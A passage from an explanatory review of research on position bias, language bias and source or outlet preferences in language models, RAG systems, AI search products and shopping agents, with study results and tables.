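Vicuna's accuracy no longer dips in the middle, and its accuracy in the worst position rose from 46.7% to 55.1%. It is still biased, because its accuracy now rises towards the end. Average and worst-position accuracy improved for all six models in the study, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

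This method requires retraining the model. Repeating the question before the documents is easier, but it deepened the dip in Vicuna's curve. Another option is moving the documents that receive most of the model's attention to the end of the input, where many models use them best. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this approach that an automated research system designed, ran and largely wrote up. On one older Llama-2 model, a single round of sorting raised accuracy from 36% to 47%. Correcting the attention scores for position before sorting raised it to 56%, but five rounds of plain sorting reached 71%. On the other model in the study, one round of plain sorting reached 95%, and the correction added nothing.

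### Does order matter in ordinary search results?

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that tests with one right document exaggerate the problem. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of giving a model search results to answer from.) A position that makes a model use a good passage more also makes it more likely to fall for a bad one. To measure the second effect, they asked a model to answer from a passage that did not contain the answer, or else to write "NO-RESPONSE". The passage's distracting effect is

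DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE)

where p is the probability that the model correctly declines. A passage with a DE above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor.

Qwen 2.5 7B used the right passage best when it came first or last among five passages. Hard distractors, which are passages likely to mislead the model, also had more effect in those positions. Their distracting effect was 36% to 44% at the start or end and 28% to 34% in between. Real searches return both right passages and hard distractors near the top. With the better search systems, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results.

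The researchers then gave four models the top five results from real searches, in five different orders. One order put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had done best in the controlled test. With that order, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a random order and 68.5% for the original search order. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% with all five orders. None of the planned orders gave significantly different accuracy from a random one.

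This does not fully explain the gaps of 16 to 26 points in *Lost at the End*, because that study also used hard distractors. However, Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the right passage is in a bad position, while Cuconasu and colleagues measured average accuracy on lists in which the right passage might be anywhere, appear more than once or be missing. The two studies agree on the practical point, since Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of reselecting or reordering passages and none improved on the usual search order. Two orders can still have the same average accuracy while getting different questions right, so the answer an individual user receives may depend on the order.

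### Newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 test with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered 500 questions per language from 20 documents, with the document containing the answer in five different positions. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the best and worst positions for four of the models without extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
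|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The large models vary far less than GPT-3.5 did. Chance alone produces some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so GPT-5.2's true bias on this task may be close to zero. DeepSeek's models varied even less when they wrote out long reasoning before answering. But the test was easy, because the researchers drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset instead of choosing plausible but wrong ones. Position still mattered in multiple-choice tests, where GPT-5.2's accuracy on Chinese questions varied by 20.8 points depending on which of the four options was correct.

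Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger effects when they moved the task itself. They put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long input, with 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, three of four recent models did about equally well in both positions, even with 64,000 tokens of input. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% of the problems at the end but only 68% in the middle. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the input length.

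A long list of unanswered problems may leave it unclear which one the user wants solved. In an earlier round with five other models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. The test therefore measures whether a model can identify its task more than how it weighs evidence. It is most relevant to someone who pastes a question into the middle of a long document. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end returned every model to within 4 points of its normal accuracy. Neither study includes the models released in the second half of 2026.

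### When two documents disagree in different languages

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested what models do when two documents contradict each other and nothing in the input shows which is right, unlike the tests described so far, where the input contained the right answer. They built collections of up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words in all, and used machine translation to produce versions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish as well as English. They inserted two invented sentences into two of the articles.

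In one example, an English article names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and a Chinese article names John Ashwren. The researchers ask the model who the original lead vocalist was, then swap the languages of the two articles, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. A model that answers "Ashwren" the first time and "Delcroft" the second has chosen the Chinese article both times. If it gives the same name twice, something other than language determined its choice, such as the position of the article or the form of the name.

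Each model received 1,200 such comparisons, or 2,400 questions, with one comparison for each combination of four kinds of invented fact, six ordered pairs of surnames, ten pairs of languages and five question languages.

The twelve models almost never mentioned the conflict. With collections of about 1,000 words, no model gave both names in more than 23 of its 2,400 answers, and GPT-5.2 gave a single name every time. With collections of 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names 13 times. It failed to find either name only twice, so a general failure to find the information does not explain why it rarely gave both.

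The wording of the question explains part of this, because it ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name. Without that instruction, and with the short collections, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers (37%). The smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 12%, and in fewer than 1% with the long collections. A request for a short answer can therefore suppress a warning the model would otherwise give. Models in Cahyono's study similarly dropped critical facts when users said they preferred brevity. But even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 resolved most of the conflicts without mentioning them, although the two statements were at most about 1,000 words apart.

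More reasoning might help models handle conflicting documents. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest reasoning setting. They cite work in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when asked to look for them. Li and colleagues studied 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without. In 38% of the cases they classified, the model without extended reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

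### Which language wins

When language did decide the answer, the models usually chose statements in other languages over Russian ones. With the long collections, eleven of the twelve models chose Russian least often of the five languages. GPT-5 mini picked the English statement over the Russian one in 93 comparisons and the Russian over the English in 4. The cause is unknown. A poor grasp of Russian does not explain the result, because the models could find the same kind of fact in all-Russian collections. The alphabet does not explain it either, since several models favoured Chinese, and neither does the amount of training text, since the models often chose Turkish over English. Models from China and from Western countries showed broadly similar preferences.

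Östling and Kurfalı say that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but language appears to play a much larger role in their own counts. They compare the 97 English–Russian comparisons that language decided for GPT-5 mini with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten language pairs. Each pair has only 120 comparisons (four kinds of fact, six surname pairs and five question languages), so the correct share is about 81%. Across all ten pairs, GPT-5.2 followed the language in 649 of 1,200 comparisons (54%), and Yi-1.5-9B did so in about 10%. Some of these answers will have followed the language by chance, but chance would favour both languages in a pair about equally.

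The language of the question also mattered. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose a statement in each language, counting only the comparisons in which language determined the choice.

| Language of the statement | Question in the same language | Question in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 87–90% |
| German | 82% | 48–68% |
| Turkish | 70% | 20–28% |
| Chinese | 69% | 20–33% |
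| Russian | 67% | 9–20% |

Two people could therefore ask the same question about the same documents, one in Russian and one in English, and get different names with no sign that the documents disagree. The articles here were translations and the facts were invented, so language was no guide to the truth. Favouring the language of the question might be sensible if local sources had more information about the subject. Östling and Kurfalı warn that people who spread false information could exploit the preference by choosing which language to publish in.

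## News articles chosen by the outlet's name

Documents usually reach a model with the publisher's name attached, and the model can give weight to the name as well as to the text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies to see whether they favoured particular news outlets, academic journals and online shops. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024 or early 2025.

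### Asking for a preference and observing one

The direct test for news gave a model the names of two outlets and asked it to rank them by their journalistic standards. In the indirect test, the model played a news editor and chose which of two stories it would rather publish. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o write 25 pairs of short news stories and attached outlets' names to them. The stories in each pair covered the same topic and had equivalent content, and the researchers controlled for their order.

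In both tests, an outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won:

P(outlet) = comparisons won ÷ comparisons entered

An outlet at 50% has no advantage. The spread of these percentages across outlets, measured as a standard deviation, shows how strong a model's preferences are. It is 0 if every outlet wins half the time. The main news test used 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. A model that always followed one strict ranking of them would have a spread of about 29 points, which is the maximum. These are the results for six of the models:

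| Model | News, asked directly | News, choosing a story | Shops, asked directly | Shops, choosing a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B version) | 21.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

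When asked directly, most of the models ranked the news outlets almost as strictly as possible. The names usually mattered less when the models also had a story to judge, but they still had a large effect. Ministral ranked shops strictly when asked directly, but showed almost no preference when two of them offered the same product at the same price. This lack of preference may be sensible, but position bias can also produce a near-even result in a balanced test.

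The order of the sources could also differ between a model's direct and indirect rankings, and how closely the two agreed varied widely across models and types of source. Khan and colleagues conclude that auditors need to test a model in conditions close to its actual use. Asking a model which outlets it trusts is therefore about as unreliable as asking it which facts belong in a summary.

Larger models generally had stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets. Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were trained on overlapping sets of web pages.

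### Swapping the names on real articles

For a more realistic test, the researchers turned to AllSides, a website that presents coverage of major events from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. They collected 3,855 events with one article of each kind. The model again played an editor, chose the article that best met journalistic standards and explained its choice. The researchers varied the order of the three articles and ran six versions of the experiment:

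| Version | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Sources hidden | The three titles and texts |
| Sources shown | The same, with each article's true outlet |
| Told not to be biased | The same as "sources shown", with an instruction to disregard preconceptions about outlets |
| Three swaps | The same titles and texts, with outlets' names exchanged between leanings, such as left and right |

Left-leaning outlets mostly publish left-leaning articles, so without the swaps, a preference for the outlets would look the same as a preference for the articles. Suppose a model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning article 100 times, and picks the left-leaning one 60 times when the labels are correct. The researchers then swap the outlet names within each pair. If the model was responding to the politics of the text, it should still pick about 60 left-leaning articles. If it was responding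 to the outlet names, it should pick about 40, because the names it favours are now on the right-leaning articles.

A result in between suggests that both the text and the outlet's name affect the choice. If the model picks 46 left-leaning articles after the swap, the average of 60 and 46 is 53, so the text accounts for 3 picks above an even split. The name accounts for 7, which is half the difference between 60 and 46. Hiding the names tests whether the two effects simply add up. If they do, the model should pick about 53 left-leaning articles.

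In the real experiment, showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles most of the larger models chose, and swapping the names changed their choices again. Right-leaning articles did well when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The text still had some influence, because the models had a bias against right-leaning articles apart from their preferences for outlets. The smaller models chose more evenly and reacted less to the names, consistent with their weak preferences in the earlier tests.

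### The same pattern in citations

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran a similar swap on a task closer to AI search, in which the model answers a question and cites its sources. They took 1,340 events from AllSides' coverage of 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article. GPT-4o wrote a question for each event that both articles could answer. Three people reviewed a sample of 50 questions and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of cases. Five models then answered every question from the two articles, once in each order, and the researchers counted the citations:

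Citation index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100

The index is 0 if a model cites both sides equally and 100 if it cites only the left. All five models had a positive index. The table also shows each index as the share of citations that went to left-leaning articles.

| Model | Citation index | Left-leaning share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 52.5% |
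| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 55.3% |

These effects are modest, but they may understate how strongly a model prefers one side when it has to choose, because an answer that cites each article once moves the index towards zero.

Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the index but left a slight lean to the left. Swapping the names nearly reversed the index. It fell about as much from correct names to no names as from no names to swapped names, as expected if the name and the text have separate effects that add up. The same pattern appeared when the user's question had an obvious political slant.

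Dai and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify an article's political leaning. GPT-4o was correct 63.6% of the time from the text, where guessing would give 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name. A model that can barely recognise left-leaning text is unlikely to be choosing it mainly for its politics. It could still respond to a difference in style between the two sides, which might explain the slight lean that remained without outlet names.

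### What the swap changes about earlier claims

Earlier studies often counted the outlets a model cited. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most often, and the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News very little. The pattern was clear for ChatGPT and Claude and weaker for Gemini. The study described this as a preference for left-leaning sources. That description fits the outlets, but the swaps suggest that such counts don't show that models choose articles mainly for their left-leaning arguments. Models can still favour left-leaning arguments in other tasks, as they did in the short answers to contested questions that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan studied.

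The swap also doesn't show why the models favour certain outlets, since outlets differ in reputation as well as politics. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite outlets that were both left-leaning and highly rated for credibility. A model that favoured outlets with a good record of accuracy, regardless of their politics, could produce the same citations. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing outlets with similar records of accuracy but different politics.

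Readers see fewer articles from right-leaning outlets whether the model is responding to the outlet's name or to the article's politics, but the remedy depends on which it is. Training a model to be neutral about political arguments would not remove a preference triggered by the words "New York Times". Dai and colleagues also warn that an outlet could exploit such a preference by publishing right-leaning articles under a left-leaning outlet's name to gain exposure for them.

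### Are the preferences reasonable?

Khan and colleagues do not take a position on whether models should have these preferences, some of which look like good judgement. In one test, models chose between two paraphrases of the same research abstract for a university reading list, each labelled with a different journal or conference. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A fixed preference for famous names would not produce such differences, so the models seem to have learned what each source is known for.

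When the researchers replaced each journal's name with its h5-index, a measure of the journal's standing, the models also uniformly favoured higher values, both when asked and when choosing papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h of a journal's articles from the past five years have at least h citations each.

Other credentials had less consistent effects. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favoured those with more when it chose between articles. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. Both give the same information, so the inconsistency is a fault whether or not older outlets deserve more trust.

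The form of a name could also matter. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. The figure was 51%, close to no preference, with the address of its X page. The model did recognise the service by its website. Most models treated a source's name and its online addresses alike when they looked similar, so someone could register an address resembling a trusted outlet's and benefit from its reputation.

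A sensible preference for some outlets over others can still be too strong for the task. An outlet's reputation should matter most where the text cannot be checked, but an editor choosing between two accounts of the same event can judge the text itself. In Khan and colleagues' first news test, the two stories had equivalent content, yet the outlets' names still produced large differences in the models' choices.

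### Why one instruction worked and others did not

In the AllSides experiment, the instruction told models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to look for a well-rounded view and evidence for the article's claims. This did little to reduce the preference, and for some models it increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles they chose.

Dai and colleagues got a similar result with two instructions for citing sources. One asked for an unbiased answer and unbiased citations, and the other asked the model to analyse each document's possible political bias before answering. In nearly all cases, both instructions strengthened the lean to the left. The study does not establish why. The instructions may have drawn more attention to the outlets' names, and the models may have treated the outlets they already favoured as the unbiased ones.

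Instructions did work when the model chose among Amazon sellers. Khan and colleagues used 59,375 snapshots of products in France, Germany and the United States, each offered by several sellers. With no guidance on what to prioritise, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to choose by price, it did so 70% of the time. When told to choose by delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9% without guidance.

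The Amazon instruction was to give more weight to price, while the news instruction was to stop giving weight to the outlet's reputation. Prices are numbers in the listings, so the model can compare them. To ignore an outlet's reputation, the model would have to detect how much the name was affecting its choice and correct for that. Even with the Amazon instruction, the model failed to choose the cheapest seller in 30% of cases.

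Hiding the names works better than telling a model to ignore them, but it removes useful information. Dai and colleagues advise against it as a general solution because a model that cannot see who published a document may be more likely to cite an unreliable one. Chat assistants already cite unreliable sources even when they can see the web addresses. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found about 130 disinformation sources among those that assistants cited on the war between Russia and Ukraine, and about three quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

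### Do AI search products cite the same outlets?

In the experiments so far, models received a fixed set of articles. An AI search product also selects which articles the model receives. An outlet may be missing from an answer because it blocks the AI company's software, the search engine ranked it too low, or the model received its article and did not use it. Only the last reflects the model's own source preference.

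Dai and colleagues tested the search step by giving the same pairs of articles to six retrieval programs, which rank documents by how well their text matches a question. The programs' citation indexes ranged from −2.8 to 1.6, compared with 5.0 to 10.6 for the language models, and swapping outlets' names changed them little. On these balanced pairs, the lean therefore came from the language model. But commercial search engines also use signals such as a site's popularity, so this result does not show that they are neutral.

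*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the largest audit of citations in real conversations. It covers 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where people put questions to two AI search systems and could vote for the better answer. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang classified each outlet's political leaning by whether mostly registered Democrats or mostly registered Republicans shared its links on Twitter, and its quality by combining several published ratings.

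| Company | News citations to left-leaning outlets | To right-leaning outlets | To high-quality outlets | To the 20 most-cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

Most of the other citations went to outlets in the centre. As in the laboratory results, right-leaning outlets hardly appear and most of the cited outlets have good ratings. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

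The differences between companies suggest that the models' preferences only partly explain which outlets they cite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in cited outlets was 0.82 to 0.99 between models from the same company, but only 0.11 to 0.58 between models from different companies. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models from different companies mostly agreed about which outlets were best when they had strong preferences. If those preferences decided the citations, the companies' products should have cited similar outlets. The search engines, and the agreements and blocks that determine which articles they can use, probably account for much of the difference.

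The near-absence of right-leaning outlets could also come from the search engines. Yang describes an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala that sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a tool combining GPT-4o with a news search service. The AI tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News. Separating the search engine's effect from the model's would require comparing the results each model received with the ones it cited, but Yang's data do not include the results received.

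Users did not appear to notice which outlets the answers cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the leaning nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected the votes, though longer answers did better. Companies that train their products on such votes would therefore get little signal to correct a skewed choice of outlets.

### Licences, blocks and product design

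The same company's products can cite very different outlets. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compared ChatGPT's website with its API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. According to The Decoder, about 13% of all references on ChatGPT's website were to the websites of *Welt* and *Bild*, compared with 2% through the API. Both outlets belong to Axel Springer, which signed a deal with OpenAI in 2023 to supply news to ChatGPT, as Axios reported in *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). The Decoder describes both as conservative, so the product's design favoured outlets of a different leaning from those the models favoured in the experiments. The comparison doesn't prove that the deal caused the difference, because the website and the API may differ in other ways.

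In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, put 100 news questions to four products with personalisation turned off (*Revealed*, 2026). The table shows how often the products' answers used the BBC, which the institute describes as the country's most popular and trusted news outlet.

| Product | Answers using the BBC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% |
| Google Gemini | 0% |
| Perplexity | 36% |
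| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% |

Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, so a general preference for or against the BBC in Google's models is an unlikely explanation. The BBC has sought to block AI companies from using its articles, and ChatGPT appears to respect this. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

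*The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, and the think tank points to the newspaper's licensing agreement with OpenAI as a possible reason. That agreement would not explain why the newspaper was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%. The test used only 100 questions, and Google produced an AI Overview for just 61 of them.

FDD (2026), a report from a US think tank, cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles for answers. If an audit finds few citations to an outlet, the outlet may have blocked the model. Researchers need to check whether the model could retrieve the articles before attributing the result to the model's preferences.

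### When users ask for a particular source

A user can try to override the product's choice by naming an outlet. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and in each question they told the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. The study therefore measured how well assistants follow that instruction and attribute their claims, rather than which outlets they would otherwise choose.

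The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of 2,709 assistant answers from May and June 2025. The figure was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants. Gemini often named the requested broadcaster without using its material. One Gemini answer named NPR, the American public radio network, as a source, but none of the 11 sources it listed came from NPR. Georgia's public broadcaster reported that assistants mostly used English-language summaries even though they were asked to use its own material.

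These errors also complicate the audits, because the source a product cites may not be where its information came from. Citation counts can show which outlets get exposure, but they are weaker evidence of which articles influenced the answer.

Products also do the reverse and use an outlet's reporting without naming it. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search turned on. About 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini did so in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. When the researchers asked for sources, the rate rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. As with the price of an Amazon product, they were asking for something the model could find and put in its answer. Asking let readers see whose reporting they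 were getting, but it did not change how the product had chosen that reporting.

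## How AI agents choose among shops, hotels and papers

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran search agents built on 12 models through 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for academic papers. A search agent is a program that lets a language model run its own web searches and act on the results. The researchers recorded both the search results that the models received and the ones they chose, which was not possible in Yang's audit.

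One request was for machine-washable Star Wars clothing in baby blue for under $50. The agent wrote a short query and received up to ten live results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address. It could not open the pages. It either selected every result it judged suitable for the user or searched again. All the agents used the same search service, so the AI companies' own search engines and licensing deals did not affect which results they received.

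### Comparing items that are not identical

In the news experiments, researchers could attach different outlets' names to the same story. In a real search, each site offers its own items, and an agent may choose one shop more often because its products fit the request better. Song and colleagues therefore compared only items that met the same requirements. The shopping requests came with a list of requirements; for the other requests, a language model extracted them. A model then read the title and excerpt of each result, without the site's name or address, and judged which requirements the result met.

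Suppose a traveller wants a hotel in Lisbon with a pool and free parking. A result from Expedia and one from Booking.com both describe a Lisbon hotel with a pool, and neither mentions parking, so they form a matched pair. A third result describes a Lisbon hotel with free parking and no pool. It also meets two of the three requirements, but not the same two, so it matches neither.

The order of the results could still decide the choice, and no single correction would work for every model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop in a mock online store with two rows of four products. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two in the middle. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Song and colleagues instead rotated each list, a method that Blankenstein, Yu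 and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, had used for agents choosing among software tools. With three results, the agent makes its selection three times:

| Run | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

Every result appears once in each place. To compare A with B in first place, the researchers check whether the agent selected A in run 1, when A was first, and B in run 3, when B was first. A wins if the agent selected A but not B, and they tie if it selected both or neither. The researchers make the same comparison for second and third place.

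### From choices to a score

A site's average result in these comparisons would be misleading, because it depends on the opponents. A shop that mostly appears beside unpopular sites would look better than it is. The researchers therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors who have not all met each other, in a version that allows for ties. It gives each source a rating, β. When an item from source a meets an item from source b, the three possible outcomes have these weights:

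Only a's item selected: exp(βₐ)

Only b's item selected: exp(β_b)

Tie: ν × exp((βₐ + β_b) ÷ 2)

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The tie parameter ν is larger when ties are more common. A computer finds the ratings and the value of ν that best fit all the comparisons, and the researchers shift the ratings so that the average source has a rating of 0. A source's *preference score* is the probability that it beats this average source minus the probability that it loses:

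Score = (exp(β) − 1) ÷ (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β ÷ 2))

If a shop has a rating of 0.3 and ν is 1, the weights are 1.350 for the shop, 1 for the average source and 1.162 for a tie, which add up to 3.512. The agent selects only the shop's item 38.4% of the time and only the other item 28.5% of the time. The score is 0.350 ÷ 3.512, or about 0.10, so the agent selects the shop's items about ten percentage points more often than the average source's.

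To allow for chance, Song and colleagues redrew the requests at random 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings each time. They called a source preferred or dispreferred if its rating was reliably above or below 0 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and neutral otherwise. A neutral label means only that there wasn't enough evidence to show a preference either way. Across pairs of sources, the results implied by the ratings correlated with the actual results at between 0.54 and 0.76, so a rating describes a source's general standing better than its chances against a particular rival.

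### Which sources the agents favoured

For every type of request, all 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others. The table shows the four most frequent sources of each type, which supplied about a quarter of the results.

| Request | Source | Range of scores across the 12 models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Amazon | −6 to +27 |
| Products | Walmart | +11 to +25 |
| Products | eBay | −18 to +23 |
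| Products | Target | 0 to +12 |
| Places to stay | Tripadvisor | −14 to +5 |
| Places to stay | Facebook | −52 to −19 |
| Places to stay | Expedia | −21 to −3 |
| Places to stay | Booking.com | +6 to +21 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| Papers | ScienceDirect | −1 to +18 |
| Papers | OpenReview | +1 to +29 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 to −5 |

Of the 144 combinations of twelve models and twelve sources, 110 showed a preference for or against the source. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. Models had opposite preferences on only two of the twelve sources, Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 nano avoided and several other models preferred.

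Some of these preferences look sensible. Among the 20 most frequent sources of products, most models avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A video about a pair of headphones can mention every feature the user asked for, but it is of little use to someone who wants to buy headphones. Similarly, when a user asks for papers, a post on the blogging site Medium may cover the right topic without being a paper.

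Preferences between sites of the same kind are harder to explain this way. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones.

### When the better item comes from an avoided site

Source preference matters more to users if it can outweigh the quality of an item. To test this, the researchers looked at pairs that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They call it an *inversion* when the agent selects the worse item and leaves out the better one:

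Inversion rate = inversions ÷ comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items

These are the medians across models and types of request:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

Agents chose the worse item 19% of the time when both sources were neutral. This is the baseline, since agents sometimes choose the worse item for reasons unrelated to its source. When source preferences favoured the worse product, the rate ranged from 54% for GPT-5.4 nano to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although the Gemini figure comes from only 39 comparisons. Avoidance of a source usually affected choices more than preference for one. For example, when GPT-5.6 Luna chose products, it picked a worse item from a preferred source over a better one from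 a neutral source 30% of the time, but picked a worse item from a neutral source over a better one from a dispreferred source 78% of the time.

The 68% figure leaves out every case in which the agent selected both items, and agents could select as many as they liked, so it does not mean that users lose the better item two times out of three. The dispreferred sources also include social media sites, so in some inversions the agent chose a shop's listing over a post or a video.

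"Worse" also has a narrow meaning here, because the judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt contained evidence for it. If one listing says "machine washable" and the other does not mention washing, the second counts as worse even if the shirt is machine washable. An agent that selects the second may be assuming that a familiar shop's shirt meets the requirement.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a similar result in a more controlled experiment. It gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in head-to-head comparisons where the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time. A rating about 0.075 stars higher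 was enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time.

This seems to conflict with a 68% inversion rate, but Chu and Hou listed every product's price, rating and number of reviews, so the models could compare the products directly. They describe the brand as a tiebreaker that matters most when product information is ambiguous. Live search results are often ambiguous in this way because each excerpt mentions different things. The comparison is loose, though, because a product's brand differs from the site that sells it.

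### Hiding the source and swapping the labels

Matching cannot rule out every other difference between two items. For example, Walmart's listings might be better written than its rivals'. Song and colleagues tested the effect of the source itself by showing 11 of the models two altered versions of the same result lists. One version had no web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". The other restored only the addresses.

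When models saw the original lists instead of lists with the sources hidden, the scores of preferred sources rose by an average of 5.8 points and those of dispreferred sources fell by 5.9. The scores moved in these directions for every model. For nine of the 11 models, restoring only the addresses produced more than 80% of the change. A product that removes site names from the text but leaves the addresses visible would therefore keep most of the effect.

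The second test used matched pairs of items, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred one. As in the news experiments, the researchers swapped the labels, in this case the addresses, and left the text unchanged. The agent saw each pair with true and swapped addresses, in both orders, and had to choose one item. The effect is the share of choices that went to items with a preferred address minus the share that went to items with a dispreferred one. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, chose the product with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5% of the time, an effect of 27.0 points.

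| Model | Products (points) | Places to stay (points) | Papers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

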